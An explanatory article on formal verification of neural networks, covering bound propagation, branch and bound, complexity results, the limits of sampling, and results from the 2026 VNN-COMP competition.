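# When auditors accept incomplete verification because exhaustive checks are unaffordable

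## What a check can guarantee and what the guarantee costs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network will never behave in some stated bad way. It belongs to formal verification, an older field in which engineers prove things about software and computer chips. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input in a set, including the ones nobody thought of. Auditors of AI systems (in-house teams, outside evaluators, regulators) would presumably prefer proofs, but proofs take a lot of computation even for small networks and are mostly unavailable for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with open language models of roughly two billion parameters or fewer and still had to treat each layer separately,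 because verifiers do not yet scale to a full model.

Cost is only sometimes the reason auditors accept weaker evidence, though it is the usual explanation. In other cases, more computing power would not help because nobody has written down precisely what the system must never do, the auditor has no access to the system's internals, or no law requires anything better. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the developer claimed, what proving the claim would cost, what evidence people accepted instead, and whether cost was the obstacle.

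### What a verifier may answer

The simplest neural networks are chains of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases. After that, the network is a fixed, often very large, function from numbers to numbers.

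A specification precisely defines a set of inputs C and a property P, and states that the output f(x) satisfies P for every x in C. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, the property that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one, such as every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. Proving local robustness around ten thousand photographs does not show how the network will classify the next one. Nobody has a formula of this kind for "gives no useful help to a poisoner", so an auditor cannot prove that property with any amount of computing.

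Given a network and a specification, a verifier returns "proved", "violated" (usually with an input that breaks the property) or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" for a false property. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as always being able to trust the "yes". A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated".

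An *incomplete verifier* is a sound verifier that may answer "unknown". It never returns "verified" for a property that does not hold (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), so its "verified" is as reliable as a complete verifier's. Its limitation is that it leaves some true properties undecided. The name is misleading because "incomplete" suggests to most people that the check skipped part of the job and may have missed a failure. The field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers but not missing ones: a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

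*Sampling* differs from verification because it gives statistical evidence rather than proof. The auditor runs the system on some inputs, counts failures and infers a failure rate. A failing input proves that the system can fail, but a clean run shows only that no failure was found in n trials. If the set of inputs is unlimited, more trials never turn that result into a proof, so sampling is not complete. A check that treats a clean run as proof is unsound. Auditors of large models usually accept sampling, and people sometimes call it "incomplete verification", which wrongly implies a guarantee.

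The literature does not use "complete" uniformly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. By that definition, a plain search for bad inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none is unsound but complete, since it cannot find a bad input where none exists. This usage is consistent, but a reader who meets "complete" in a technical report should check which meaning applies.

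In auditing, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The evidence can include both proofs and samples. An assurance level is a named grade of confidence in an audit's findings, based on how much evidence and access the auditors had.

### Interval bounds

A network small enough to work by hand shows how a sound check operates. It has one input and two ReLU units:

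f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The specification is that f(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. A sketch of the function shows that it is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its maximum is 0.5 and the specification holds. Nobody can draw such a sketch for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to check the specification by calculation.

Most verifiers use bound propagation: they compute, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in the set. In the crudest version the limits are plain intervals. If the inputs x of a linear layer y = Wx + b lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

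l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The reasoning is that a positive weight makes the output largest when its input is largest, and a negative weight does so when its input is smallest. A ReLU unit then turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Similarly, x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. Their difference, f, therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.0. Because the upper bound of 1.0 is above 0.6, the verifier returns "unknown". It cannot return "violated" because f might not reach that bound for any input.

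No input reaches 1.0, because ReLU(x) would have to equal 1, which needs x = 1, while ReLU(x − 0.5) equalled 0, which needs x ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic drops the information that both units depend on the same x. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a similar example. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], the sum of (x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ − x₂) is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic treats the two brackets as independent and gives [−4, 4]. This slack multiplies in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced better bounds with intervals in parts of some test networks, the final lower bound moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 in networks labelled four layers deep and by 792 in one labelled six. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is several hundred units too loose proves very little.

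### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to carry limits that remember the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the best-known version, CROWN, which encloses each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's z is never negative on the input set, the unit simply passes z through. If z is never positive, the unit outputs 0. Neither case involves any approximation. The trouble comes from undecided units, whose z ranges from some l below zero to some u above it. For these,

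αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's bent graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and any slope α in the range gives a valid lower limit.

The verifier works backwards from the output. To bound f from above, it replaces each unit with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each unit with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only a linear function of the input remains. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so the verifier can compute the last step with a formula instead of a search.

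Both units in the example are undecided. ReLU(x) enters with a plus sign and has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is 0.5(x + 1). ReLU(x − 0.5) enters with a minus sign, so its lower line α(x − 0.5) applies. Together:

f(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

The bound now depends on α. CROWN's rule sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. Here u = 0.5 and |l| = 1.5, so α = 0 and the bound is 1.0 at x = 1, no better than intervals. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 0.25, and gives a bound of 0.875. The best choice is α = 0.5, which cancels the x term and makes the bound 0.75 everywhere. No slope can do better, since at x = 0.5 the right-hand side equals 0.75 whatever α is. A slope of 1 would give 1.5, which is worse than intervals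 but still sound.

So a rule that picks each slope by looking at one unit may not give the tightest bound for the whole network. Xu and colleagues treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. This method is now known as α-CROWN. Because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, the bound is still sound if the optimiser stops early or gets stuck, though it will be looser. If the limits on the inner units are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound that a linear programming solver would obtain from the same relaxation. Xu and colleagues also use the slopes to tighten those limits, which can produce a tighter bound than the solver's.

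This takes little computation by the standards of the field. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN needs on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n units. In about a minute on one processor core, it certified a lower limit on the perturbation needed to fool a network of over 10,000 units. Computing the exact smallest perturbation with an earlier complete verifier could take several hours on a network with 300 units. Yet in the example even the best relaxation gives a bound no tighter than 0.75, so both intervals and linear relaxation return "unknown" although the property is true.

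### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, until all are decided or time runs out. The natural place to split is at the bend of an undecided ReLU, because the unit is exactly linear on either side.

Cut the example at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0 both units are inactive and f is exactly 0. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) equals x, with no approximation left. Only ReLU(x − 0.5) remains undecided, now with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The bound becomes

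f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5),

and with α = 1, which is also what CROWN's rule now selects, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The larger of the two cases is 0.5. That is below 0.6, so the verifier answers "proved".

| Method | Upper bound on f | Is f ≤ 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.0 | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, CROWN's slope rule | 1.0 | unknown |
| Linear relaxation, Fast-Lin's slope | 0.875 | unknown |
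| Linear relaxation, best slope | 0.75 | unknown |
| One split at x = 0, then linear relaxation | 0.5 | proved |

Better bounds and more splitting are partly interchangeable. Intervals alone could also prove the property, but they would need at least five pieces, one from −1 to 0.6 and then four of width 0.1. If the specification had been the false claim f ≤ 0.4, no amount of splitting would have brought the bound down to 0.4. The verifier would eventually have tried a point such as x = 0.5, found f = 0.5, and returned that point as a counterexample.

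In this scheme, a complete verifier uses an incomplete method to compute a bound for each case. That method may return "unknown", and the verifier resolves the unknowns one at a time by splitting those cases further. The complete verifier is sound exactly when the bounding step is sound, which is another reason to treat a "proved" result the same way whichever kind of tool produced it. In practice the two kinds differ even less, because every run has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also returns "unknown".

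Completeness takes some care even in theory, because a procedure must recognize combinations that cannot occur. Two units can be active or inactive in four combinations, but the example allows only three, since ReLU(x) cannot be inactive (x < 0) while ReLU(x − 0.5) is active (x > 0.5). Such contradictions are hard to spot deep inside a network. Xu and colleagues showed that fast bounds alone may miss an impossible combination and leave it permanently undecided, which makes the procedure incomplete. Their tool uses a linear programming solver for those cases and fast bounds for the rest, computing thousands of bounds at a time on a graphics processor. It ran around 30 times faster than a basic version that used the solver throughout.

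Verification also takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and bounding a network built around that layer used almost 27 gigabytes at its peak. Splitting the weights across two processors helped, but they found that once branching starts, the slopes stored for every unit take up more memory than the weights.

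### Why the cost explodes

Splitting a problem on a ReLU unit produces two new problems, one for each phase of the unit, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes of the older verifier Reluplex. With n undecided units, the worst case is 2ⁿ problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017). The networks in their experiments had 300 ReLU units each, so the worst case was 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, problems. Solving that many at a billion a second would take more than 10⁷³ years.

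Katz and colleagues argued that this does not reflect a clumsy method, by showing that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The question here is whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. The evidence for a "yes" is such an input, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

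For the hardness half they translated a classic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" becomes 1 − c, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the y's of all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network ever outputs that total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

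Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof. In one case, Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a tiny ε, but every x from 0 to 1 passes that test, including 0.5. Requiring the sum to equal ε exactly leaves only 0 and 1. The theorem stands, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also traced the difficulty to determining which units are active. Once that is fixed, the rest is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve fast, so a network with a bounded number of ReLUs is easy to verify.

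Showing that a property fails is easier to confirm than showing that it holds for every input. A violation comes with a short, checkable piece of evidence, so an outsider can confirm a developer's bug report by running one input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that verifying the property for every input is coNP-complete. Under the standard assumption that NP and coNP differ, some true properties have no short proof. Confirming a developer's claim that there are no bugs may take as much work as finding the proof did.

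The figure 2ⁿ is too high when the network has few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, work with the number of linear regions, the patches of input space on which no unit switches. For a network with ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d inputs, that number grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). With 300 units in a single hidden layer and five inputs, there are at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, which would take a long time to check but is feasible. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image, the bound is no lower than 2ⁿ. Froese and colleagues also prove that the brute-force method of checking the regions one by one is essentially optimal, provided that 3-SAT really takes exponential time.

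Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted or a rough answer would be enough. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for deep networks only four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard, so any fast and sound bounding method must be very loose on some networks.

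*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows mathematically that hard cases need not depend on exact weights, so a little random noise does not always remove them. Soltanalian built networks from 3-SAT puzzles so that the gap between safe and unsafe outputs grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, then added noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. The noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), so a verifier that worked fast on the noisy networks would solve the original puzzles.

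All of these hardness results concern worst cases. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but one has to try a particular network to learn how hard it is to check. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard, and Katz and colleagues found in practice that they could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

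They are also conditional, because nobody has publicly proved that NP-complete problems lack fast algorithms (that P does not equal NP). In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in late November that recent AI-assisted proofs had set off speculation about this problem too. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, which would leave verification hard. Even a proof that P equals NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

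### The proved network and the running one

A sound proof concerns a mathematical function on real numbers, but the deployed system is a program that rounds, and the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to construct networks with hidden behaviour that a particular precision or order of operations triggers, and every verifier they tried failed to bound what the deployed network did. Somebody has to build in this behaviour deliberately, so the result matters most to auditors who do not trust the supplier. But the proof covers only the network as written down, so any auditor needs a separate reason to think the machine computes the same thing.

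The verifier is also a program, so it can contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a flaw in an earlier tool that certifies robustness from a limit on how fast the outputs can change. For a two-unit network with extremely small weights, rounding turned that limit into exactly 0, which would mean the outputs never change. In fact, an arbitrarily small step away from the input 0 changes the network's answer. The corrected limit is about 7 × 10⁻¹², so even a tiny rounding error can make a certificate false.

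### Sampling and the rule of three

Sampling avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The auditor only has to run the system and recognise a failure, without needing the weights, a formula for the network or any splitting. The computation needed for each trial does not depend on how many switching patterns the network has, so sampling remains practical on networks too large for verifiers.

How much a clean run shows follows from a short calculation. Suppose each use of the system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty fluke:

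(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit is 1% for 300 trials and one in a million for three million trials. One failure among the n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Plain sampling therefore needs many trials to rule out rare failures, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Better estimators can reduce that number, but they require further assumptions. A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A system that handles a billion requests a day with a failure rate just under one in a million could fail almost a thousand times daily, and the three million clean trials would be consistent with that rate.

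Random sampling can miss a violation that would prevent a sound verifier from proving the property. In the small network, three more ReLU units can add a narrow spike of height 1 and base width 0.002 at x = 0.7. The function then exceeds 0.6 on a stretch 0.0018 wide, or 0.09% of the input range from −1 to 1. An auditor who draws 300 inputs at random will miss that stretch about 76% of the time and correctly report a failure rate below 1%, even though the property f ≤ 0.6 is false.

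Searching deliberately for failures, as attackers and red teams do, finds spikes like this one more often than random draws do, but it does not supply the missing guarantee. Ladner and Althoff observe that an attack produces a single bad input and cannot rule out a worse one. If the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the inputs were chosen for seeming likely to fail rather than at random.

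The rule assumes that the auditor draws inputs independently from the same mix that the system will meet in service. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are not independent, so they count for far fewer than ten thousand trials. If the mix of users changes after release, the 3/n bound may not hold for the new mix. A hostile user breaks the assumption altogether, because they will search for the input that makes the spiked function fail, x = 0.7, rather than draw x at random. Once they find it, the failure rate for their requests is 100%.

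## The 2026 neural network verification competition

VNN-COMP, the competition whose scoring is discussed above, is the closest thing to a public record of how much computing time sound checks take. Researchers have held it every year since 2020. Teams enter verifiers, and other researchers (often the same people) propose networks and properties. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines and publish which properties it settled and how long it took. Every property has a precise specification and anyone can download the networks, which removes most of the usual obstacles to a sound check. When the best tools leave a property undecided, the reason is therefore usually a lack of time or memory, or a limit of the method.

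### Time limits and points

In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each team chose one of three Amazon machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores plus a graphics processor with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the tools ran on the 24-gigabyte machine. Ladner and colleagues define an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances whose time limits may add up to no more than six hours. Two of the thirty benchmarks exceeded that limit, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. A tool that used all the time allowed would have run for 132 hours, an average of about 141 seconds per instance.

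With 10 points for a correct answer and minus 150 for a wrong one, an answer that is right with probability p earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points, which is positive only when p is above 0.9375. Below that, a tool does better to return "unknown". The effect shows in a benchmark called safeNLP, with 1,080 instances. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, settled 963 of them but made 86 errors, ended on −3,270 points and scored nothing. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without any splitting, settled only 823, made no errors and scored 76 out of 100.

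The deterrent has limits. Each benchmark score is the tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's points, with negative totals counted as zero, so once a tool's total is below zero, further errors do not lower its score. Being right 94% of the time is also too weak a standard for a proof. SobolBox, another entry, samples inputs, searches from those with the most extreme outputs for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and returns "proved" if the outputs it finds do not break the property. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Nobody refuted 204 of these answers, and SobolBox tied for first place with sound verifiers on two benchmarks. Its only two errors were on image-generating networks, and they reduced its score there to zero.

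### What the tools had to check

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on five benchmarks of very different sizes. The tool combines the α-CROWN bounds described earlier with branch and bound.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Instances | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
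| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some verification checks have become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units and five inputs each, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them.

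The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation verification takes. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property and left more than a third of the transformer properties unresolved. This is partly due to how the proposers chose the instances, but much of the difference comes from the size of the input set. The VGG-16 properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A small enough change leaves few units undecided, so the verifier has little to split. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of the eighteen properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took 17 to 19 minutes each, and no other tool solved two of them.

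Most of the image benchmarks allow only tiny changes to the input. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The MetaRoom benchmark covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees by a camera on an indoor robot. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, but a camera on a working robot will move much further. Some benchmarks cover larger input sets, for networks with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a control system holds over the system's whole bounded state space. Three tools settled all twelve instances, whose networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

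SafeNLP comes closest to the systems most AI auditors deal with. Its two networks, with about 4,000 parameters each, classify sentences for chatbots. One handles questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property covers a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. The two leading tools found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the developers had trained both networks to resist such failures. A proof for one of the other boxes doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that lands outside the box.

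These results do not measure how hard a typical network is to verify, because the proposers picked instances that would separate one tool from another. For the two ResNet benchmarks, they removed images that plain CROWN could already prove. For the vision transformers, they removed both these images and those where a standard attack found a failure. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing the same function. SuperSimple proved nothing on the two ResNet benchmarks, but this does not show that fast bounds are useless for such networks, because the removed images were the ones on which a basic version of those bounds succeeds. On a malware benchmark with no such filter in its description, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances.

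### Rankings and errors

These are the main-track results. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
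| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, and SuperSimple settled 46% with no splitting. The last column is easy to misread as a count of false proofs. It also includes "violated" answers that came with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which would explain many of its 955. The single error of α,β-CROWN must be of this kind too. It occurred on an instance that no tool settled, and the organisers count a "proved" answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

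Vibecheck, a program written largely by AI, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Its score was within 3% of the winner's, and the organisers recorded no errors. Competitive verifiers have evidently become much easier to write, but that does not shorten the search they have to run.

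The 2025 competition used the same point system and six-hour rule (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won that year too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The two years' scores can't be compared, because each is relative to that year's best tool and the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Both reports list the same version identifier for NeuralSAT's code, so if the entries are right, the tool dropped from second place to fourth without changing. The organisers would like future competitions to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

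### 832 hours without an answer

One 2026 benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, came out of an attempt to measure certified accuracy properly. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out without an answer, using about 832 machine-hours, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

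Each distance in this table is the largest allowed change to each colour value. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

| Images and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
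| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 misclassifies 1,463 of the 10,000 unmodified images. For 6,028 images, α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the network's correct answer. Another 1,433 queries timed out. These presumably all concern correctly classified images, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample and requires no search. That leaves 1,076 images that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found an allowed change that causes a misclassification.

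An auditor may conclude that the network is correct and robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of these images. The gap consists of 1,433 correctly classified images that the verifier left undecided, which count neither as robust nor as failures. Of the correctly classified images it did decide, 85% were robust, but the auditor cannot extrapolate from them. The undecided images were the ones too hard for the verifier, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion. In the competition, Vibecheck took about four seconds to find a counterexample for an instance from this benchmark that α,β-CROWN had left undecided.

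The undecided share also makes it hard to compare networks. Either the normal or the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 could be more robust, even though the normal one's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. The normal network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, which is inside the wide network's range. The same uncertainty affects the other two pairs. A developer who picks the network with the higher certified accuracy may be picking the one that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

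Testing more images would not help much. With 10,000 images, the sampling error in the certified share is about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, while the undecided images leave a gap of fourteen points. Only more computation per image or a better method can close that gap, and nobody knows in advance how much computation is enough. Kaulen argues that better certified training has little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees on a reasonable budget. The obstacle in this case is computation, since the specification is exact and the weights are available. The accepted substitute is a lower limit reported with the number of timeouts.

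### When "proved" is wrong

In the competition, a tool that returns "violated" must supply the input that violates the property, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A "proved" answer needs no supporting evidence and stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the proofs counted in the table are claims that no other tool refuted.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" for all 200 vision transformer instances, taking about a second for each of the first hundred. α,β-CROWN returned it for 123 and Vibecheck for 111, with up to 100 seconds for each instance. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. The results don't show which, because the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the instances with findable failures, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received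 full marks, which cut α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark to 61.5.

Two other benchmarks are designed to catch such bugs. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the hardness proof described earlier does. SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some of which hide counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Together, the tools found counterexamples in 45 of the 60. SuperSimple's search, which uses one of those standard attacks, found none, so an attack that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, even when the network is small enough to verify. SuperSimple still did not return "proved" for any of the 45, because it requires a bound before giving that answer. CORA also found no counterexamples and made no errors. NeuralSAT made eight errors, all on instances with a valid counterexample, but the published results do not show whether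 it returned false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

Vibecheck never returned "proved" for any of the roughly 1,180 main-track instances with a known counterexample. The rule of three would put its rate of false proofs on such instances below about 0.25% if they were independent random draws, but more than half come from safeNLP, and teams could practice on the benchmarks before submitting. Unless somebody has proved a verifier correct, the evidence that it is sound comes partly from sampling.

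Rounding can make results disagree even when the tools have no bugs. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to participants on behalf of the organisers, Wu (2025) described inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers computed the 2025 results with and without a small tolerance, and the choice swapped fifth and sixth place. A tolerance can also make contradictory answers count as correct. The output of the small network from the previous section never exceeds 0.5, so the property f ≤ 0.50005 is true. Suppose a tool returns x = 0.7 as a counterexample. The output there is 0.5, which is 0.00005 short of a violation, so the input passes as a counterexample under a tolerance of 0.0001, even though "proved" is also a correct answer.

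The 2026 rules limit the damage. A counterexample must lie exactly within the specified input set, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overrules any tool that returned "proved". If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, as with x = 0.7, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample does not overrule other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed software also rounds, so its result can differ from exact arithmetic when a case is very close to the boundary. The verifiers round as well. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a graphics processor, which lets it handle larger networks.

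The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "proved" answer. A separate program could then check the proof step by step, and an auditor would need to trust only that program, which can be much simpler than a verifier. The proofs' length is likely to be the difficulty, since a branch-and-bound proof has to cover every case the search split off.

### Memory

Memory is a limit as well as time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded 2,048 inputs at once on a very wide network, which needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor that most teams used. They tried two ways of sharing the load between two processors.

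In tensor parallelism, each processor stores and computes half of each layer. This cut peak memory for that network from almost 27 gigabytes to 13.5 per processor. In deeper networks, however, their version falls back on interval bounds inside the shared parts, which produced the very loose bounds mentioned earlier. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before computing the layer and discards it afterwards. The bounds are identical to the last bit, but peak memory on wide networks fell by only 34 to 39%. They also used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 ResNets.

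A rough formula from the same work shows why sharing out the weights goes only so far. Suppose a network has d layers of equal width, and the verifier holds C matrices of bound coefficients in memory at once. One processor then needs room for d + C matrices. With P processors, each needs room for

d/P + 1 + C,

where the 1 is the layer currently in use. For d = 4 and C = 2, going from one processor to two reduces the requirement from six matrices to five, and no number of processors brings it below three. The savings in the experiments were larger than the formula predicts, probably because a single processor also carries overheads that it leaves out.

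## Collision-avoidance networks and aviation certification

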